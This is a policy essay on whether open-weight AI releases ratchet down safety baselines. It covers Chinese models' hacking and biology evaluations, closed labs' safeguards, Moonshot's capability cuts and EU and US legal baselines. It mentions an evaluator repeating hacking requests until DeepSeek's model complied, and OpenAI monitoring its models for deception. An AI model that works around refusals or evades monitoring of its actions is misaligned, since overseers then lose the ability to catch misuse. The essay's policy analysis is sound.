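*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important open-weight releases. Those from January 2025 to August 2026 all came from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI), except OpenAI's gpt-oss.

By Epoch's general index, gpt-oss didn't advance the frontier. It scored 140.8, while an Alibaba model released eleven days earlier scored 145.8 and DeepSeek's R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2. The margins of error overlap, and gpt-oss did better than its rivals on some biology tests, but nothing suggests that it advanced the whole field. When Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, the model was about six months behind the closed frontier. Two days later, it was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, but it scored 323 against 337 for K3.1 Pro.

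So large American companies with closed models do publish weights near the open frontier, as the ratchet argument predicts. Mozilla adds that a major US lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. But these releases have mostly placed below the Chinese ones in the general rankings, and a release that trails the best open-weight model in every dangerous skill does not change the baseline.

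The companies that did raise the baseline published much less about safety. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The non-profit SaferAI gave the model hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses, and it refused none of them. CAISI's assessment was slightly more favorable, finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did but might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, so AISI repeated the request. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the government tests.

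Z.AI has since become more careful, with its staged release of GLM-5.3 and the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. But before October 2026, none of these Chinese developers appears to have justified a frontier release by publishing a marginal-risk comparison. They may have reasoned that way in private, or they may not have needed a reason because nobody required one.

Moonshot couldn't have justified releasing K3 on the grounds that it only matched existing open-weight models, since K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack and GLM-5.2 reached only step 11. It would have had to accept a small increase in risk or include closed models in the baseline.

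### What closed developers did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards in 2026, while open-weight models were improving quickly.

Anthropic offered restricted access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which covered a few large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them $100 million in free use. IAPS thought the programme left gaps because it seemed to exclude the big makers of control equipment for power grids and water plants. Even so, Anthropic gave up sales so that defenders would have a head start.

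OpenAI became stricter in August, less than two weeks after the date Moonshot had set for publishing K3's weights. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Fortune noted that OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing at that level.

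The measures delayed work and used a lot of computing power. Besides the two-week training pause, OpenAI stopped many other Astra jobs until it could move them to better-protected systems. It also began checking the internal activity and actions of its strongest models for signs of break-ins or deception. These checks take about 20% as much computing power as the work being checked. Staff are expected to halt a suspicious run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

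These cases count against the idea that careless rivals lower everyone's standards, but they are a weak test of the ratchet, which predicts looser safeguards where open-weight models have caught up. No open-weight model could do what Mythos Preview or Astra could, so neither company could have claimed that its safeguards had become pointless.

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 is a better test case. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, was only a few months behind it in hacking and biology. Yet Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, so Anthropic evidently hadn't relaxed its model's refusals to match GLM-5.2. This is one company over a short period, though, and competitive pressure could take longer to have an effect.

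The best evidence for loosening is Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to adopt certain future safeguards whatever its competitors did. The company was responding to its rivals in general, not specifically to open-weight models, and no company has announced that it used a clause to lower safeguards already in place. Thresholds have not visibly risen either. OpenAI still measures biological danger against the tools available in 2021, and it classified Astra as Critical rather than raising the threshold.

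### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot was the first leading Chinese developer to publish something close to a marginal-risk argument for a frontier release. It had noticed that Kimi kept getting better at hacking as the company scaled up post-training, the stage after a model's basic training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in later training. Before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

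Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

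| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Because of the cuts, K3.1 Pro was behind DeepSeek's model instead of ahead of it. Moonshot therefore avoided raising the open-weight baseline on this test by giving up some of its model's ability. In this case, marginal-risk reasoning made a developer more careful, an effect its critics rarely discuss.

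But the cuts removed only 9.5 points, and the published model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3 had about three months earlier. Without V4.1-Flash or another strong open-weight model, 81% would have been a huge advance in what anyone can download, but DeepSeek's release made it look like no advance.

Moonshot's own justification goes further, because it also compares the model with closed ones. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that Moonshot tries to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

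This baseline moves, despite the word "absolute", because every stronger closed model raises it. Moonshot also doesn't name a level of hacking ability at which it would refuse to publish a model. If Moonshot treated three months as a rule, defenders would always get a delay of at least that long, which is better than nothing but shorter than the lag AISI measured. To use that time, they would also need a closed model whose owner allows security work.

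Maier calls the argument serious and openly made, but notes that outsiders can't check a comparison based on an internal test. They can now test the published weights but not the version without the cuts, so they have to take Moonshot's word for how much ability the cuts removed.

Moonshot may have had other motives. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that use AI to find security flaws. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. Both gave the company good reasons to show restraint, whatever it thought about marginal risk.

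### Other reasons the lag could shrink

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer that is behind learn from a closed model without access to its weights. It could shorten the lag even if no developer compared its model's risks with those of other models. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 partly on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable.

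The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's uneven abilities as support for this. K3 came close to the best American models on popular tests but scored 32% on the Chrome flaws, against 76% for the leaders. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking.

That's plausible but far from conclusive. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 is also well behind in mathematics, which Anthropic has no obvious reason to block. Perhaps Moonshot concentrated on the skills that popular tests reward. K3.1 Pro's jump from 33% to at least 81% also shows that an open-weight developer can improve a model's hacking skills quickly. Moonshot says this gain came from its own training. Z.AI similarly says of GLM-5.3 that "every gain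 comes from post-training" on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training can include distillation, so these statements don't rule it out.

Training a model to a given score also takes less computing power than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 took about an eighth of the computing power of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released three months earlier with practically the same score. By December 2025, DeepSeek had gained about four more points with almost no increase in training compute. Moonshot says K3's new design gives 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, though that figure depends on how one measures intelligence.

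Cheaper training also benefits the leaders, as Pilz and colleagues pointed out, so it shortens the lag only if followers gain more, for instance because they can copy methods that the leaders had to discover.

The simplest explanation may be commercial. A company that can't sell the best model can give away a very good one and earn money from the services around it. For example, anyone may use and modify Kimi K3, but its licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has offered the large Qwen3-Max only through an API.

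In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert calls the future of open models "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". Another Interconnects article describes a crowded market in which users concentrate on very few open-weight models. That gives each developer a strong reason to publish its best work quickly, even without marginal-risk reasoning.

### Telling the explanations apart

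These causes can operate together, but they predict different things.

If distillation is the main reason open-weight models catch up, they should do so fastest in skills that appear freely in closed models' answers and slowest in skills that filters block. The lag should also grow when companies restrict access. Mythos Preview is a natural test because very few people could collect its answers. If open-weight models match its unfiltered abilities as quickly as they match those of models on general sale, distillation can't explain much. The comparison would have to use skills of similar difficulty, since Mythos Preview may be harder to match regardless of access.

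If cheaper training is the main cause, the lag should shrink in both blocked and unblocked skills, including for developers with no access to closed models' outputs. Epoch's estimates of training compute would help show whether followers are getting more out of the same computing power or just using more of it.

If commercial strategy drove releases, developers would release a model's weights as soon as it was ready, and keep models closed once selling access made them more money. They would do so whether or not the model was more capable than those people could already download. So far, this pattern fits the Chinese releases of 2025 and early 2026 better than marginal-risk reasoning does.

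A developer following marginal-risk reasoning would finish a dangerous model, hold it back or weaken it, and publish the full version after a rival had released something similar. To detect this, outsiders would need to know when the developer finished the model, which rivals it tested against and when, and whether the comparison ever led it to withhold anything. Companies almost never publish such records. Moonshot's two versions of K3.1 Pro come closest, because they show what the company could have released as well as what it did release.

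Moonshot's next model should therefore help show whether the company sets its own limit on hacking ability or follows what rivals have released. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a model that solves 95% of Moonshot's hacking test. If Moonshot then lets its own model's score rise from 81% to 93%, DeepSeek has in effect set Moonshot's limit. If Moonshot keeps the score near 81% when it could easily go higher, it has a limit of its own.

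## Moving and fixed baselines in law

A company can change its baseline by editing its own safety framework. When a government chooses a moving or fixed baseline, the choice binds every company its law covers and usually takes longer to change. Europe and the United States have tried both kinds of baseline.

The moving baselines mostly apply to closed models. They determine how well a company must guard its weights, or which countries it may send them to. This is a narrower use of marginal-risk reasoning than justifying the publication of a dangerous model because a similar one is already online.

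### Europe's exemption for weaker models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to comply. Alexander Zacherl, who was vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, reproduces the final text in *Code of Practice* (2025).

One of the Code's commitments requires companies that sign to protect unpublished weights from theft by insiders and outside attackers. They must plan for outsiders including a team comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed measures include encrypting the weights, registering every device that holds a copy, and checking the backgrounds of staff who might gain access.

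A model is exempt from this commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The likely reason is that few people would bother to steal a model when a better one is free.

Suppose a company has a closed model that scores 70 on some test of ability, and the best open-weight model scores 67. The Code requires the company to protect its model's weights. If another developer then releases an open-weight model that scores 72, the company may drop those protections. But if the company's own model also scored 72, it would have to keep them, because the exemption applies only to models that are inferior to an open-weight model.

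The Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, or whether the closed model has to be worse at everything. This matters for a model like Kimi K3, which did much better on popular tests than at attacking the Chrome browser. A closed model slightly behind K3 overall could still be much better at attacking browsers, and so well worth stealing. The exemption is safe only if the closed model is weaker in every dangerous skill. Publishing its stolen weights online then wouldn't shorten the warning window.

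The exemption covers security, so the company must still assess what its model could do and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether companies may also compare themselves with competitors when they choose safeguards against misuse. One of those colleagues, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code.

The uncertainty comes partly from how the Code describes the dangers. For hacking and weapons, it refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" but doesn't specify the baseline. A developer whose model matches GLM-5.3 could argue that its model doesn't significantly lower the barrier for hackers because GLM-5.3 already has. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies, could answer that the model does, because the barrier should be measured from a world without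 such models.

### Comparing with a model that passed

The Code also contains a better kind of comparison. A company can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a given risk. For example, it doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk, and it may also avoid publishing a summary of its safety report.

The reference model must have acceptable risks. Unless it was already on the market when the EU published the chapter in July 2025, its developer must have completed a full risk assessment and sent the AI Office a report. A careless company therefore can't create a new reference by publishing a dangerous model. The company making the comparison also needs the reference model's weights and all the other information a full assessment would require. Downloading a rival's model probably won't be enough, because developers rarely publish everything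 about a model's training and safeguards.

The new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general ability and of the relevant danger, apart from a negligible margin of error. But the Code lets companies disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially raise the risk. Small increases could therefore add up. Suppose model B scores 3 points above model A, and the company treats the difference as minor. If model C may then use B as its reference, C can score 6 points above A without anyone having fully examined the increase.

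This can happen only if the shorter assessment of B counts as a full one, which the Code leaves unclear. The AI Office could prevent it by requiring every comparison to be made against a model that outsiders have evaluated.

Mistakes can also be corrected. If A loses its status as a safe reference, companies that relied on it have six months to find another or do the assessment work they skipped. This works reasonably well for a closed model, because its developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model would be finishing its assessment half a year after losing control of the weights.

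### A definition that follows the frontier

The AI Act's basic definition of "systemic risk" also moves, because it refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". As the best models improve, a model has to be more capable to qualify. The Act also sets a threshold that stays fixed until someone changes it. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

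The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the law to follow the frontier more closely. In the statement that Zacherl reproduces, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They asked the European Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

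This would help a small regulator concentrate on the models most likely to have new abilities. But a dangerous ability remains dangerous when better models appear. If a model can guide a novice through making a known virus, it can still do so two years later, when dozens of models are more advanced. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", according to The Next Web.

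### The American export rule

The US government wrote a moving baseline into its export controls in January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations abroad, with exceptions for trusted companies and countries. The Bureau used training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability.

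The Bureau exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. It reasoned that because anyone could download the better model, people planning to misuse AI would have "no incentive to divert" the weaker one. It set the threshold at the amount of computing a developer would need to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one, according to a combination of widely used tests. A model trained with less needed no licence. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this threshold as able to "float upwards" as better open-weight models are published.

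Suppose the best open-weight model is weak, so the 10²⁶ limit applies. A company that trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations needs a licence. Somebody then releases an open-weight model with abilities that take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach. The company no longer needs a licence, even though its model hasn't changed. A company that used 4 × 10²⁶ operations still needs one.

The calculation gets harder because some developers, such as DeepSeek with R1, train far more efficiently than others. If the most efficient developer needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach a given ability, a less efficient one might need eight times as many, or 24 × 10²⁶. Whether a closed model trained with 10 × 10²⁶ operations is exempt depends on which developer's efficiency counts. Companies could ask the Bureau to decide, or classify their own models using official guidance.

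The rule had the same weakness as the EU's exemption, because a combined test score can hide a large advantage in hacking. A larger gap was that the Bureau didn't control published weights, so a company could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. That would have given the weights to the people the rule was meant to keep them from, and also exempted weaker closed models.

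The Bureau chose not to restrict open weights for several reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the best open models trailed the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now", giving the examples of independent safety researchers and small companies that build translation tools. It also wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread around the world, which is the purpose of the warning window. But the rule protected that time only against theft and export, so a developer could still end it by publishing a model's weights.

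If the rule had survived, controls on a given closed model might have lasted only until open-weight models caught up, which now takes months. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, citing the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries. The rule is an example of how a government can write a moving baseline into law, but there is no record of how it would have worked in practice.

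### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on new models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to one of several kinds of disaster. To meet the definition, the disaster must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

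The definition excludes risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form, provided it is available "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are the general-purpose models on which developers build AI products. Suppose a new model explains a dangerous step in growing a virus. If a textbook already explains it just as well, the model's explanation doesn't count toward its risk. If the only other sources are foundation models, including open-weight ones, the explanation still counts, no matter how many of them already provide it.

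This is a fixed baseline because it refers to non-AI sources, even though it has no date. It could still drift, because people can paste a model's answers onto an ordinary website, and a developer might then argue that the website is a separate source. A court could reply that the information still came from a foundation model. Adding a date, as OpenAI did with 2021 and Anthropic with 2023, would avoid the argument.

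The exclusion also covers only information. A model that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight does more than provide information, so the developer can't discount this danger by pointing to a textbook or to GLM-5.3.

California's phrase "materially contribute" also matters because two equally dangerous models could both contribute to the same disaster. Under Meta's test, each model can be excused because the other exists.

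But California fixed only the definition of the danger. Each developer still chooses its own thresholds and decides how to respond when a model crosses one. A framework could still contain a clause like OpenAI's about careless rivals, as long as the company publishes it and follows its own rules. The law makes it harder for a developer to deny that its model is dangerous on the grounds that other models are too, but it sets no level of danger at which the developer must stop.

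New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This test is absolute because it depends on the harm a model could cause, not on how the model compares with a rival's. Lawyers could still have made rivals' models relevant by arguing that a risk is reasonable when the same help is free elsewhere. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's disclosure rules.

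### Monitoring open weights

In July 2024, NTIA recommended against immediately restricting open weights. It wanted the US government to collect evidence about open models, judge that evidence against agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access. The Bureau relied on this advice six months later when it left published weights out of its export controls.

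Monitoring avoids imposing burdens for a danger that may never appear. With open weights, though, the warning has to come before publication, so officials would need to test closed models and assess what would happen when someone publishes an open-weight equivalent.

The White House began something similar on 3 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order requiring a framework for testing new models before release, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Participation is voluntary. In August, people familiar with the discussions told The Daily Signal that the framework didn't include open models but might in future. The Next Web likewise described it as a review of certain closed frontier models for hacking risks.

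As of August, the framework covered only releases that companies could reverse. It could give early warning of a dangerous skill in a closed model. But an open-weight developer could raise the baseline without any review under the framework, and other companies could then compare their own models with that higher baseline.

The table shows how each rule responds when someone publishes a stronger open-weight model.

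| Rule | What changes | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU security commitment | Weaker closed models no longer need the required protection against theft | The duty to assess risks and find them acceptable |
| EU definition of systemic risk | The definition rises if the new model is among the most advanced | The 10²⁵ computing threshold |
| US export rule, rescinded | More closed models could leave the country without a licence | No controls on published weights |
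| California's SB 53 | Nothing, because other foundation models don't count as alternative sources | The definition of catastrophic risk |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Nothing automatically | Open models outside the review |

### What happened with medical devices

American regulators have used a moving baseline for medical devices since 1976. Under a procedure called 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called a predicate. The new device may use different technology if it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. Once cleared, it can serve as the predicate for a later device.

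*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain back from DePuy's ASR XL, an implant in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. The chain included 95 devices and spanned more than five decades. DePuy didn't have to show in a clinical trial that the ASR XL was safe before selling it. The company recalled it in 2010, after patient data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

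A manufacturer can truthfully describe each device as similar to the one before it, even if the last differs a great deal from the first. When a manufacturer voluntarily recalls a predicate, devices that relied on it can stay on the market, and new ones may still be able to use it for comparison. The EU Code's six-month rule is better in this respect because it requires companies to reassess when a reference model fails.

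In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had gone through 510(k) clearance and 21 (19%) through premarket approval, the FDA's stricter process. Checking for equivalence to an earlier product often failed to catch serious problems. The figures don't show that 510(k) devices fail more often, since far more devices take that route.

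The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Surgeons can stop using a recalled hip, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so drift is more dangerous for AI. On the other hand, every faulty implant endangers another patient, while a second model with the same hacking skill may add little danger if attackers already have the first. Devices are more like careless chatbots than like open-weight hacking tools. The FDA also reviews each claim of equivalence, but an AI company usually judges its own.

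The cause of the drift also differs. With medical devices, the danger comes from changes that the manufacturer and regulator wrongly consider harmless. An open-weight developer may deliberately improve a model's programming skill because customers want it, even though the same skill helps attackers. More accurate testing would catch a defective hip implant, but it wouldn't remove this conflict between serving customers and limiting misuse.

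### Why trains are different

GAMAB, a European transport principle, avoids this drift by requiring each new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. It suits trains because better technology, such as better brakes, often makes them safer. But a model that gets better at finding software flaws also becomes more dangerous. If regulators applied GAMAB to the hacking ability of open-weight models, they would freeze that ability at its present level unless stronger defences offset any increase.

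GAMAB also applies to the overall risk of a system, so a railway can be worse in one respect if it makes up for this elsewhere. An AI developer might fairly argue that a closed model's stronger refusals compensate for its greater hacking skill, but users of an open-weight model can remove the refusals and keep the skill.

Finally, railways have long accident records, and their passengers aren't trying to cause crashes. AI developers must estimate what attackers will do with a new model, and those attackers will look for whatever the tests missed. Even a company that sincerely wanted to meet an "at least as good" standard would have trouble proving that it had.

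### Four remedies and what they cost

On the invented hacking scale from earlier, the best open-weight model starts at 60, and models become unacceptably dangerous above 80. Seven releases, each 3 points above the previous best, bring the top score to 81. The remedies below would have different effects on that sequence, and also on a case where a developer beyond the law's reach published a model at 81 straight away.

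| Remedy | Seven releases of 3 points | An outsider publishes at 81 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated baseline | Shows the full rise but blocks nothing | Shows how far the danger has risen |
| Absolute ceiling of 80 | Blocks the seventh release | Still binds everyone else |
| Shared limit of 6 points a year | Spreads the rise over three and a half years | Can't restore the lost time |
| Independent tracking | Gives warning as the total approaches 80 | Tells defenders what attackers can now do |

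A dated baseline would stop companies from making a danger seem to disappear by comparing their models with newer ones. It's the easiest remedy, and Alaga and Chen already want developers to say which baseline they use. But to measure how much a model helps beyond the tools of 2021, testers must find volunteers who will work without AI and haven't already learned the answers from it. And once every new model is far above the 2021 level, the comparison can't show which one is the most dangerous, so companies would also have to report the difference from current models.

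**An absolute ceiling** is the only one of the four that blocks the seventh release because of the level it reaches. It does the most harm once somebody has exceeded it. After a foreign release at 81, the ceiling no longer keeps that ability from attackers, but it still deprives hospitals and small companies of a supplier they might trust more. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this problem in its export rule, calling controls on models already available abroad "ineffective".

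A government could reduce this drawback by borrowing the word "inferior" from the EU Code and letting developers publish a model above the ceiling if it is weaker, in every dangerous skill, than one already online. After the foreign release at 81, they could publish at 80.5 but not at 84. The baseline would then rise only when somebody broke the rule or compared the models incorrectly.

This exemption would have drawbacks. A weaker model can still add risk if it is cheaper to run, better known, or useful in combination with the stronger one. The exemption would also give a company a reason to welcome a foreign competitor's dangerous release, or even to help with one. A regulator should therefore compare the models itself and be able to refuse the exemption. It should also be able to raise the ceiling if society's defences improve, as the critics accept.

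A shared limit on cumulative increases would stop developers from avoiding control by taking smaller steps or taking turns. It could also lengthen the warning window. Suppose the best closed model scores 74 and improves by 14 points a year, while the best open-weight model scores 67 and is allowed to improve by only 6. After a year they score 88 and 73. At the closed model's rate of improvement, the lead has grown from 7 points, or 6 months, to 15 points, or almost 13 months.

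The difficulty is deciding who gets the 6 points. If the first developer to publish can use them all, companies will race to release early in the year and may cut testing short. If a regulator divides or sells them, it may favour large companies, since a small laboratory can do little with a fraction of a point. A limit on pollution has the same problem, but regulators can measure tonnes of carbon. There is no agreed unit for hacking danger, and a developer can't give back points it has used by mistake.

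A yearly limit by itself also sets no cap on the total. It slows the rise, which helps only if defenders use the extra time. A developer outside the agreement can use up several years' allowance in a day with one publication.

Independent tracking would tell governments how close total risk is to the danger threshold without relying on companies that want to release their models. Williams and colleagues think a gradual rise in that risk is especially plausible when no regulator or other body monitors it. AISI and CAISI already test some of the strongest open-weight models, so a tracker could build on their work. It would also need to measure things they rarely do, such as how much it costs attackers to run a model, which skills different models combine, and how well ordinary defences work.

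The EU Code could supply part of this. Companies that sign must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest danger level they have reached, and must give the AI Office their complete framework. The office could compare these estimates and warn hospitals or software companies that a new capability was probably coming. The forecasts would not cover developers that hadn't signed, and these might include the ones most likely to publish their models' weights.

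Tracking requires people who understand the models. In the statement that Zacherl reproduces, the Code's safety chairs backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They added that, in the office, "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". Such a team would also need to be careful about what it published, since naming the model most useful to hackers could help those who didn't know which one to download.

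Unlike a ceiling, tracking wouldn't deprive anyone of a useful model, but it wouldn't stop a release either. Even with a clear warning, a government would still need the legal power to delay publication, or the money to strengthen defences before the weights were released.
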